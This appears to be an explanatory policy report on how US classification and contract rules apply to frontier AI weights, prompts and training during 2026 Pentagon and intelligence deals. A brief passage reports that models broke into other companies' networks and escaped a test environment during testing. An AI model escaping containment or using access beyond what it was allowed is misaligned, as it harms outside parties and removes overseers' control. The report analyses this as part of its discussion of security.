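Google signed a deal on April 27 to allow its AI in classified military work, while some of its researchers were protesting against the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing Pentagon contract and would provide API access to its models.

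An API lets one program send requests to another. With ordinary API access, the customer's software sends a question to the developer's servers and gets back an answer, and the customer never handles the model's weights. On an air-gapped network, the servers must also be inside the network. Google could supply them from its own authorized air-gapped systems, but it has not said whether it is doing so.

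Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The news site The Information reported that Google had also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which repeated that report, called the contract more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly objected that Google "can't veto usage." Google says it still believes nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

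"Safety settings" could refer to filters around Gemini or to behavior trained into its weights. Google's commercial API already lets customers loosen some filters, so the promise may not require a new version of the model. If military administrators can change the settings themselves, Google needs little access to the network after installation. Otherwise, Google needs cleared people there or a way to send in updates each time a setting changes.

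### Eight companies on May 1

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some news reports count seven because the Pentagon left Oracle out of its morning release and added the company a few hours later. Oracle (2026) published its own announcement the same day.

The release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies," though the label fits some better than others. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply the models that the Pentagon wanted as replacements for Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are included mainly for their cloud services. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI models run on and also publishes its own models, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that he wanted open-source models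 as well as proprietary ones, which probably explains why Nvidia and Reflection are on the list. Theft is no longer a concern for a company once it lets anyone download a model's weights, but the Pentagon still has to worry about tampering.

The agreements cover IL6 networks, which handle data up to Secret, and IL7 networks. IL7 is not part of the Pentagon's formal scale. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

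Breaking Defense also reported that the eight companies' AI was now approved for both levels, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* said it was unclear whether all of them had full authorization yet. DefenseScoop's account fits the evidence better. The Pentagon wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were still finalizing contract details. Officials also have to approve each environment in which a model will handle classified data. The Pentagon gave no starting dates and did not disclose what it would pay, if anything.

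Better evidence of actual use came in September, when Michael compared ChatGPT and Grok with Claude based on what Maven users had told him. He was describing the move away from Claude on classified systems, so ChatGPT and Grok were evidently each running on at least one such system by then. Vincent's account of his remarks includes no similar information about Gemini.

The table gives the position of the four main developers on the Pentagon's classified networks.

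| Developer | Network level | Host cloud | Known contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement covers IL6 and IL7; levels in actual use not disclosed | AWS, under a March 2026 contract; Microsoft separately offers OpenAI models in its Secret and Top Secret clouds | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions; OpenAI runs the safety software; oversight terms redacted |
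| Google | Agreement covers IL6 and IL7; levels in actual use not disclosed | Not disclosed in the announcements | Any lawful government purpose; API access; Google reportedly adjusts safety settings on request; full text not disclosed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Agreement covers IL6 and IL7; levels in actual use not disclosed | Not disclosed in the announcements | All lawful use; other terms not disclosed |
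| Anthropic | IL6, through Palantir; about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models by September 2026 | AWS, inside Palantir's environment | No agreement on "all lawful uses"; excluded from Pentagon contracts |

### GenAI.mil is a separate system

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for everyday AI use, offers tools under some of the same brand names, so people easily mistake news about it for news about classified networks. The site operates at IL5, so users may not enter classified information into it.

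Google's Gemini was the only big commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil for the site's first eight months. OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the site on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but staff could not use it until August 31, when the Pentagon also added Grok. According to Vincent, the Pentagon intends the new version, ChatGPT Mil, for unclassified paperwork in areas such as planning, policy and logistics. Grok may well have reached Maven before GenAI.mil, since Michael said Maven had finished moving off Claude "months ago."

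GenAI.mil is far larger than any classified deployment that the Pentagon has described. By May 1, more than 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million people eligible to use it had done so, and the War Department said they had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents." But one official with access told Vincent that they could not build agents on the site or connect other software to it. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription.

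### Intelligence agencies late in 2026

Intelligence agencies have been making their own arrangements with the developers. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA plays a leading role in a voluntary government program for testing models, but the deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Testers can do a lot through an API, so they don't necessarily need a model's weights to have access to it. If OpenAI takes part, it may need separate terms with the NSA, given its March announcement.

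On December 8, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA was working with AI companies to counter foreign spying threats. The NSA did not say whether it had also asked developers to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as news reports had claimed that week.

The same day, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading US AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China's work on AI. The briefings are meant to help American companies keep their lead, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). They appear to break with a long-standing policy against spy agencies passing foreign trade secrets to private American companies to give them a competitive advantage.

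In these briefings, the government shares classified information with the developer, which does not have to give the government a model. Attendees need Top Secret clearances, and back at work they are restricted in how they can use what they learned. An engineer who has learned how a Chinese laboratory trains its models is not allowed to tell uncleared colleagues or include the information in an unclassified research plan, and most of the people who build the commercial models are likely to be uncleared.

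## Which stages of a model's life the classified rules reach

A developer might train a model for its ordinary customers, adapt a version for the government and send that version to a Secret network. Three kinds of approval could apply: a facility clearance for a company, a contract security specification (DD Form 254) for one classified contract, and an authorization for a particular cloud or network. All three protect the government's information, so they usually matter only once the model, or someone working on it, comes into contact with that information.

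The table shows whether each approval requires anyone to protect the model at a given stage. It assumes that the developer trains on unclassified data and that a cloud provider or defense contractor runs the classified system. Other arrangements exist, and Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ across Pentagon systems.

| Stage | Facility clearance | Contract security specification | Cloud or network authorization |
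|---|---|---|---|
| Research code and data | No | No | No |
| Training run | No | No | No |
| Stored commercial weights | No | No | No |
| Commercial serving | No | No | Only for a service approved for government use, and then for unclassified data |
| Adaptation for government | Only if the work uses classified information | Only if the work uses classified information | Only if the work takes place on an authorized system |
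| Transfer to the classified network | Only if the people delivering the model gain access to classified information | Can set delivery terms | Covers the receiving equipment |
| Classified copy | Yes, for a company that runs the system | Yes, for that company's contract | Yes |
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, for any company whose staff can read them | Yes, for that company's contract | Yes |
| Later updates | Not for the training; yes for company staff who install them | Not for the training; yes for installation by a contractor | Covers installation, not training |

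The first three rows stay the same even if the developer holds a clearance. If an engineer at a cleared company left the commercial weights on an unprotected laptop, the company would not have broken the industrial security rules.

Commercial serving is a partial exception. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for work at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, the top grades for unclassified cloud services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Servers need to use a model's weights to answer questions, so an approval like this helps protect a copy of them. But it covers only the environment that officials examined, and the developer may serve the same model to everyone else from other machines. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon spent months on security testing before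 it approved a military ChatGPT for unclassified work. That approval does not cover the systems on which OpenAI trains its models.

### Adaptation for government

Whether the classified rules cover the adaptation stage depends mostly on what the engineers use to adapt the model. Anthropic told the court that it had developed "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks and that it built its Claude Gov models using direct feedback from national security agencies. It did not say whether any of that feedback was classified.

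Much of this work doesn't require classified information. To stop a model from refusing documents marked Secret, engineers can write fake reports, put Secret markings on them and train the model to summarize them. To improve its understanding of a dialect, they can train it on recordings and texts that anyone can buy. The developer can do all of this on its ordinary computers, so the government version may be stored on the same systems as the commercial weights for its first weeks.

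Real feedback is harder to handle. An analyst might notice that the model misread an intercepted message. If the analyst sends the developer the message itself, only cleared people working on an approved system can see it. The analyst could instead send an unclassified description, such as "the model confuses two military ranks in this language," and the engineers could write their own examples. This is much easier for the developer, but it loses detail.

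The 2025 Pentagon agreements raise the same problem. The Intercept reported that they allow the developers to receive benchmark datasets for military uses. A developer can run an unclassified benchmark on its usual systems but not a classified one, even if it only wants to score the model, not train it on the questions.

When an agency shares classified material, box 8 of the contract security specification limits where the work can happen. If box 8 lists only government buildings, the developer's engineers cannot use classified examples to adapt the model at the company's headquarters, even if they hold clearances.

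According to AIChief, Anthropic's public sector chief stated in a sworn declaration that cleared staff built the company's models for classified use. Their clearances give some protection against a spy on the team, but do not show where the team worked, because cleared staff can also do unclassified work in an ordinary office.

### The classified copy and its original

A copy of the commercial weights is better protected as soon as it is on a Secret network, although the file is unchanged. The locked rooms, cleared administrators and air gap protect everything stored there, including unclassified files such as phone lists and software manuals. Strictly speaking, weights trained on unclassified data are also unclassified, so the term "classified copy" describes only where they are stored.

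Installing the copy does not make the original classified, because information becomes classified only when an official decides that it meets the legal conditions. The government ordinarily could not classify the original anyway, partly because the developer still owns it.

Moving the Venado supercomputer to a classified network did not classify o3 everywhere. OpenAI kept serving the model to the public, storing its weights in ordinary data centers and giving uncleared engineers access to them. It would have had to stop all three if every copy of o3 had become classified.

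Taking a copy back out is harder than putting it in. Staff normally have to treat a disk from a Secret system as Secret until a reviewer establishes that it holds nothing classified, and no reviewer can read a trillion numbers and judge what they reveal. If the weights have not changed, a reviewer can instead compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint, with the hash of the developer's original. If the two match, the file is almost certainly the same one that came in. Nobody has much reason to do this, since the developer already has the original.

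The rules are less clear about what happens to the copy when a contract ends. Under the Department of Defense's instructions for DD Form 254, a contractor may keep classified material for two years afterward unless the government customer objects, and can ask to keep it longer. Weights that contain nothing classified might not count as classified material. In that case, the developer would have to rely on its agreement with the cloud provider to get an old copy deleted.

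### Prompts, outputs and updates

Once people start using the classified copy, the classified material is mainly in what they type, the documents they attach and the answers they receive. Under guidance that the Information Security Oversight Office issued on March 30 (ISOO, 2026), agency staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that officials have not accredited for that information.

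ISOO also tells agencies to find out what kind of system they have before deciding what to put into it. It describes three:

- An open system can learn from its users and surroundings, and its behavior may change over time.
- A closed system stays the same after deployment unless developers or administrators modify it.
- An asymmetric system takes in outside information, such as new web pages, but does not pass on what users tell it.

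A model with fixed weights on an air-gapped network is closed in most respects. But ISOO also associates closed systems with predictable output that is the same each time for the same input, which doesn't describe language models well. As Anthropic noted in its complaint, a model can answer the same question differently because it picks its words partly at random. An agency that tested a system by asking it the same question twice might wrongly conclude that it was learning.

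A safer test is whether any process writes users' material into the weights. If none does, administrators can delete the conversation records and any attached database, leaving a model that retains none of that material.

Updates involve stages in both halves of the table. The developer trains a new model under its own security, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. That decision protects the Pentagon's network from an unwanted model, but does not protect the computers the developer used to train it.

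People can also carry information in the other direction. OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will help improve its systems over time. Suppose one of them learns on a Secret network that the model fails at a particular military task. The researcher can work on the general weakness back at the office if they can describe it without revealing anything classified. They can't add the actual failures to the training data for the next commercial model, because its weights might then contain classified information that OpenAI's security officers would have to deal with.

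### Training on classified data

Everything above assumes that models are not trained on classified material, but in March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to do that. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the most detail. A copy of a developer's model would be trained on classified data in an accredited data center to produce a version for military use. The Pentagon would still own the data, and the developer's employees would see it only in rare cases and with clearances.

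The defense official behind the report said the Pentagon would first try unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models worked. Earlier contracts had covered only training older computer vision models or training on commercially available data. None of this shows that training on classified data has begun.

The change matters because training, unlike answering questions, alters the weights. If a model is trained often enough on an unusual sentence from a report, such as one about where an informant meets their handler, it may learn to complete that sentence. A user who types the first half could then get the second half, even if the report isn't in the prompt.

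Everforth ECS, a government contractor that sells services in this area, describes two ways to get training data out of a model. Someone who can only query the model can send many questions and study the answers, for example to infer whether it was trained on a particular document. Someone who has the weights can examine them directly and try to reconstruct some of the data. The company concludes that a model trained on sensitive data takes on the classification of that data. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the conclusion is sound as a working rule, because nobody can show that a large model no longer contains a given fact.

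The law seems to lead to the same result. Weights trained on Secret reports can contain information from those reports, so producing the weights would probably count as derivative classification. The developer would also have produced them for the government, so they would probably meet the ownership condition that commercial weights usually fail. The Pentagon would therefore have to handle them as at least Secret, or as Top Secret if any of the reports were Top Secret.

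It could even have to handle them at a higher classification level than any of the documents. In February 2024 the Pentagon's central AI office was preparing a classification guide for language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that an official there named Lugo said details of where and when a unit will be, or passages from maintenance manuals, can each look unclassified but reveal too much when combined. Language models are very good at combining such details. An interagency team was also working on guidelines for the rest of the government.

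Public guidance does not yet fully cover the plan. ISOO's notice, published in the same month as the reports, requires agencies to follow the existing rules for classified information. It gives no instructions for classifying weights or training models on classified information, and its list of authorities includes no classification guide for language models. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* covers security throughout an AI system's life, including when engineers create the model, but it helps staff choose protections for a system, not decide the classification level of its weights.

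The Pentagon could answer the question contract by contract. It mainly gives contractors classification guidance through the contract security specification. An official could write in box 13 of that form that any weights trained under the contract are Secret, along with the partly trained versions that engineers save during training. An internal classification guide may already contain such a rule.

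The hardest practical problem is controlling what each user can learn from the model. When a model reads documents from a database, the database can withhold files the user isn't allowed to see. Information learned in training isn't divided into files within the model's weights, so it can't be withheld this way. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one trained model, staff could learn things above their clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Filtering the answers would help, but a determined user might get past the filters by rephrasing a question many times. The safest arrangement is a separate model for each group of people allowed to see the same secrets, but this costs more and gives each model less data to learn from.

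Mistakes would also take a lot of work to fix. A 2024 blog post from Canisius University describes a Secret-level model that gives an answer containing Top Secret information. The model would then be Top Secret, and administrators would have to take it offline immediately and start cleaning the machines. They would also have to go back to an earlier version or retrain the model without the document the information came from, because they could not simply delete the information from the weights.

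Even this plan would leave the commercial weights where they are. The data center would train a copy, so the original would be unchanged and the developer could go on selling it. The trained copy would be very sensitive, and nobody could send it back to the developer's ordinary systems. Someone who stole the original would not get the military secrets but would still get the general ability to reason, write code and plan, which the developer paid for and which makes the model worth stealing.

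### An illustrative calculation of theft risk

A made-up example shows how little good security at one site can do when the same weights are in many places. A model has 21 copies, 20 of them commercial and one classified. Each copy has a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year. The calculation also assumes that:

- the thefts are independent, so losing one copy does not make it more likely that the owner will lose another;
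- the copies are identical, so a thief needs only one;
- nobody steals the weights by another route, such as from the computers that trained the model.

Each copy has a 99 percent chance of staying safe for the year. The chance that all 21 stay safe is 0.99 to the 21st power, or about 81.0 percent, so the chance of losing at least one is about 19.0 percent.

Now suppose that excellent security at the classified site cuts that copy's risk to 0.1 percent. The chance that every copy is safe becomes 0.99²⁰ × 0.999, or about 81.7 percent, so the chance of losing at least one falls only to 18.3 percent.

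| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of losing at least one copy |
|---|---|
| 20 commercial copies at 1% each, no classified copy | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a classified copy at 1% | 19.0% |
| The same, plus a classified copy at 0.1% | 18.3% |
| Commercial copies at 0.9% each, classified copy at 0.1% | 16.6% |
| Commercial copies at 0.1% each, classified copy at 1% | 3.0% |

A classified copy of a model adds to the risk of theft, and securing that copy can only keep the added risk small. Cutting the risk to each commercial copy from 1 percent to 0.9 percent lowers the overall risk more than twice as much as making the classified copy ten times safer.

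Independence is the weakest assumption. A developer probably protects all its commercial copies in similar ways, and one stolen administrator account might open all of them. In the extreme case, a single event with a 1 percent chance exposes all 20 commercial copies. The total risk is then about 2.0 percent, and better security for the classified copy cuts it by nearly half, to 1.1 percent. The classified copy therefore matters much more in relative terms than it does under independence, although the absolute gain is still less than one percentage point.

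Correlation can also make the classified site's security irrelevant, because an intruder may take the weights from the training cluster before anyone has made the other copies. A competent thief would also look for the copy that is easiest to steal. The real figure therefore depends heavily on the worst-protected place that holds the weights, which is unlikely to be a Secret data center.

The calculation fits government versions less well because their weights differ from the commercial ones. A thief who wants a model that will readily handle intelligence reports might prefer Claude Gov. The classified copy of that model could be one of only a few, so its security would matter much more.

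### Whether classified work protects the rest of the company

Classified work could still protect the commercial weights indirectly by making the whole company harder to spy on. It probably does so to some extent, mostly through people.

Investigators check the background of each employee who applies for a clearance. They may find debts, undisclosed foreign contacts or a history of mishandling information, any of which might also worry an employer who gives that person access to the model's weights. Cleared staff then get regular security training on how foreign intelligence services approach their targets. The same training helps engineers recognize a fake recruiter who wants a copy of the model instead of military secrets.

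Some reporting duties extend beyond classified work. Part 117, the federal rule on industrial security, requires a cleared contractor to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations. A cleared developer that suspected spying at its unclassified training cluster would probably have to report it. Cleared employees must also report contacts that suggest a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. These reports could bring government help that an uncleared company would have to ask for.

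Other duties are narrower. The rule's requirement to report cyber incidents immediately to the Pentagon applies to systems approved for classified information, so a break-in at a commercial data center would not trigger it. The required insider-threat program is meant to protect classified information. If a developer has put its government business in a cleared subsidiary and excluded the parent, the FBI reporting duty would apply to the subsidiary's locations, but the parent might own the training cluster.

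The number of cleared people also limits the effect. If one in twenty employees with access to the commercial weights has a clearance, government investigators have never vetted the other nineteen. Many uncleared employees may be ineligible because they aren't US citizens. According to AIChief, Anthropic and the government argued over whether the company's foreign employees were a security risk. Vetting the Americans who work on Claude Gov would not settle that question for the commercial models.

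The 2025 agreements provide for Pentagon briefings on missions and threats. A warning about a particular hacking method could be very valuable to the engineers who defend the training cluster, but if it is classified, an uncleared security team cannot hear it, and a cleared manager may not be free to explain why the team should change a setting. Unclassified warnings would spread further inside the company. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials. OpenAI listed the group's topics as emerging capabilities, privacy and national security challenges, and did not specifically mention protecting weights.

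Classified work may also create new risks. A foreign intelligence service that once wanted only the weights now has a second reason to recruit the company's employees, and those who advertise their clearances online are easier to find. The developer's best security staff may also spend their time on the classified project because the government inspects it.

There is little direct evidence. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, which suggests that the Pentagon's security agency looked closely at the company's ownership and managers. But Lin's order describes the resulting clearance as enabling Anthropic to support classified projects, and does not connect it to the security of the commercial weights. A useful test would compare how many people could copy a developer's weights before and after it got its clearance, how quickly it noticed unauthorized access, and how often outside testers broke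 in. None of the court filings or contract documents described so far contains such figures.

A little evidence suggests that a clearance does not ensure that a developer has its research systems under control. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Anthropic had held its Top Secret clearance since at least February of that year. In those incidents models escaped a test environment, and a company that contains its models poorly could still protect its weights well against theft. But containing models and protecting weights both depend on knowing what is running inside the research systems and what those systems can connect to, and the reviews for a facility clearance do not require anyone to check either.

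## Why commercial weights and training are not classified

Theft of a frontier model could damage national security, and expected damage is the usual reason for classifying something. The main legal obstacle to classifying these models is that they belong to the companies that made them, and the government's contracts do little to change that. A company would also find a classified model very hard to train and almost impossible to sell to the public.

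### Who owns the weights

An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. Obama's 2009 order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information.

A standard commercial model doesn't meet this condition. The developer trains it with money from investors and customers and decides who can see the weights. An agency that sends questions to the model gets answers but no rights in the weights. An agency that installs a copy on a secret network can decide who uses that copy, but it did not originate the weights, and the developer can still sell the same model to others.

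A model that the government paid someone to develop does meet the condition. Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to train a model that identifies radar signals. The company produces the weights for the government, so an official may classify them even if the company keeps the copyright or a patent. But the official must still be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, so a model that schedules truck repairs might not qualify.

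It is harder to decide whether a developer produced a model "for" the government when it built a government version at its own expense. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for national security agencies and used their feedback, so it produced them "for" the government in the everyday sense. But if the everyday sense applied, officials could classify anything a company made with a government buyer in mind.

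NASA's rule on proprietary proposals suggests a narrower reading. Companies write proposals for the government in the everyday sense of "for", but NASA does not assume it can classify them. If another agency's national security interests may be involved, NASA tells the company to protect the proposal "as though classified" and asks that agency for an advisory opinion. If NASA can't identify such an agency, it tells the company that the proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction for classification purposes and should go to the Information Security Oversight Office.

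"For" probably means at the government's request or expense. No public ruling appears to have applied the condition to model weights. A developer that relied heavily on an agency's instructions for its government version would have a weaker case that the condition doesn't cover its weights than one that worked alone.

Many models will have mixed funding. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements initially paid each developer about $2 million for prototypes, which might cover adapting a model but not training one. Engineers can sometimes keep the adaptation separate from the original model by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small file of additions, called an adapter.

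Much of a model consists of large grids of weights. A grid with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. An adapter for it might consist of two thin grids, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000. Their product is a full-sized grid of changes to add to the original, but the two thin grids hold only 320,000 numbers, 0.32 percent as many. The Pentagon could pay for the adapter and classify it while the original weights stayed private and unclassified. Anthropic has not said whether it built Claude Gov this way.

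### What rights the Pentagon wants in AI models

Ownership is partly negotiable, and the Pentagon has told its buyers to negotiate harder. In April 2025 it published its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition*, and in August it added a fifteen-page supplement on AI. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a long article for business lawyers, Trope quotes much of the supplement and examines some of its nine references to retraining models.

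The supplement lists model weights among the data a program may need, because they determine whether the Pentagon can maintain a model, retrain it or modify its behavior. If a program plans to retrain a model or move it to another platform, its buyers should work out how to secure rights to the weights, the training data and the documentation. A program might want these rights, for example, to avoid depending on one contractor, let other companies modify the system, or transfer it to coalition partners.

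The military learned the value of such rights from buying aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force had bought equipment without the technical data rights they later needed. The Air Force wanted to be able to maintain its C-17 transport planes at government depots, but some suppliers declined to provide the data. A model that only its developer can retrain would leave the Pentagon in a similar position.

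Vendors usually keep more rights than the supplement's list of desired terms suggests. Under its standard rules, the Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely with government money and more limited rights where a company paid part of the cost. For commercial software, it normally accepts the license that other customers get. Officials wrote these rules before anyone had to decide whether model weights were software, data or something else. Most of the rules don't apply by default to other transaction agreements, so the developer and the Pentagon can negotiate nearly any division of rights in those agreements.

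Trope observes that AI developers tend to keep their models as a "black box" that customers cannot open. The supplement also recognizes that the Pentagon may buy AI as a service. Trope writes that the government may then be unable to do anything to the model directly unless the contract gives it access. Trope's main criticism is that the supplement does not settle who will control retraining, which could let the military adapt a model for a use the developer had ruled out. However, the supplement lists protecting privately developed technology as a possible goal, so the Pentagon isn't asking its buyers to demand everything in every deal.

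A license to use or retrain weights doesn't make the government their owner. But if the Pentagon acquired full rights in a model and control over who could see it, the legal argument against classifying that model would be much weaker. Broader rights could also make theft easier, because another contractor retraining the model, or an ally running it on its own computers, would need a copy of the weights.

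### Contract terms follow the government's information

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the industrial security rules protect classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. A model developed by a contractor is therefore covered only if it is classified, which again raises the question of who owns it.

The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires the contracting agency to put suitable security clauses in a classified contract and give the contractor the classification guidance it needs for the work. For an AI service, the official writing that guidance has to consider the documents analysts will enter and the reports the service will produce. The developer's earlier training of the model is normally outside the contract, much as the Pentagon can buy printers for a secret office without classifying the factory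 that made them.

A prototype agreement may bring more of the developer's work under the contract, such as tests on military data, but the guidance still covers only what the developer does for the Pentagon under that agreement. The Pentagon could ask for better protection of the commercial weights in an ordinary contract term, without classifying them, but the small sums it committed in 2025 gave it little leverage.

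### What a classified training run would involve

If a developer treated a new model as Secret from the first day of training, everyone who could read the weights would need a clearance, including many of the engineers who fix failed training runs and the technicians who maintain the storage systems. Trope writes that getting a clearance takes many months and sometimes more than a year. A researcher hired to work on one model might not be cleared until the developer had moved on to the next.

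The limits on citizenship would do more lasting damage. A developer would have to move some of its best foreign researchers off its main project or give them work that didn't require access to the weights. The second option would be hard because researchers test ideas by training a model and examining the results closely. If officials also classified the training methods, foreign researchers could lose access to methods they had invented themselves.

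The buildings would need approval too. Frontier developers train on thousands of chips, often in data centers that another company owns and that serve other customers. They would have to separate the classified cluster from everything else, install approved locks and alarms, and control the repair staff. One-way transfer equipment makes it fairly easy to copy data into an isolated cluster, but engineers also bring in new code every day, and an attacker could hide malicious code in it.

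The developer would then have to get the finished model out, because it trains models mainly for customers, who can't connect to a Secret network from the internet. In theory, the weights could stay inside a protected site while a gateway let out only the answers. One problem is that a limit on outgoing traffic would not be enough to stop a thief who had disguised the weights as answers, so the gateway would have to inspect what it let through. If a hypothetical two-terabyte model produced a trillion fragments of text a day for customers, at roughly four bytes each, four terabytes would leave the site every day, which is twice the size of the weights.

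These objections are weaker for unreleased models. A research cluster doesn't serve millions of customers, so the developer could isolate it without closing its business. The protection would end when the weights moved to commercial servers, but some models stay inside a company for months, and those are usually its most capable.

### Restricted Data and patent secrecy

Two older laws let the government impose secrecy on knowledge that private people produced with their own money. Neither would readily cover model weights.

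The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 redefined it. The category now includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data can be restricted even if the government doesn't own it and didn't pay for it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone works it out, unless the government has declassified it.

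In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the Atomic Energy Act to classify parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

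Model weights don't fit the definition of Restricted Data well, because a general-purpose model isn't data "concerning" atomic weapons in any ordinary sense. But a model might contain some Restricted Data or be able to generate it. A chatbot that helped a user solve a weapon design problem could arguably create Restricted Data on a commercial server without anyone at the company knowing. This is one reason for tests like the one Anthropic ran with nuclear weapons specialists in 2024. If testers found such an ability, the sensible remedy would be to filter the answers or retrain the model. Restricting the whole model because of its nuclear weapons information would take it off the market and still leave equally capable models without that information unprotected.

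Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies review sensitive patent applications. If one concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent and Trademark Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device he had designed. After public protests, officials withdrew it within months.

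A secrecy order requires a patent application, and developers keep their weights as trade secrets instead of patenting them. An order could cover a new training method if the developer tried to patent it, but the developer can avoid that by not filing. An order would also add little protection, since it mainly forbids disclosure. Developers are already unwilling to disclose their weights, and they need better defenses against theft.

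Congress could pass a similar law for AI. The president could also remove the ownership condition from the classification order, but that might have limited effect because classification mainly binds government employees, contractors and people who have accepted a duty of secrecy. A company with no classified contract could reasonably question whether any law required it to comply. Rules restricting published research would also face First Amendment challenges.

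### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 frontier models began to produce results that the NSA would almost certainly have classified if its own mathematicians had found them.

Anthropic published the first of these results openly in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with fewer scrambling steps than normal. Neither attack affected any system in use.

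*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were also privately telling officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

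VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three did, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's work nearly stopped in November. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

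In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, "tightened security around our most capable models" and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and described the restrictions as their own.

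That fits the law. Cryptology is one of the subjects that Obama's order allows officials to classify, and the damage from disclosure would be easy to describe. But private researchers found the weaknesses with private models. Under the order, a contractor that produces information it thinks should be classified protects it and sends it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. The agency still has to apply the ownership condition, so on the public facts it would probably have to leave the original findings unclassified. It could classify its own analysis of them, such as a list of the military systems they affect.

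The NSA may want firmer control. According to Reuters' sources, it has shared proposed rules with the companies that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA could try to put them in contracts, and work done under such a contract might then count as produced for the government. Using contracts would be difficult with Anthropic, which is excluded from new contracts with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department.

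Google previously kept a quantum computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, and Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* says the decision backfired. A company that restricts its own findings also decides how well to protect them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how many employees can still see the weaknesses or what "tightened security" consisted of, and they don't have to follow the government's rules for storing secrets of similar importance.

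### The argument over classified-style protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for giving frontier training something like classified protection in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to determine which country has the greatest military power, and thinks a determined foreign intelligence service could easily steal the leading companies' secrets. His proposals include air-gapped data centers guarded like military bases, strict vetting and clearances for researchers, and work inside secure rooms. He does not think a private company can reach that standard without government help.

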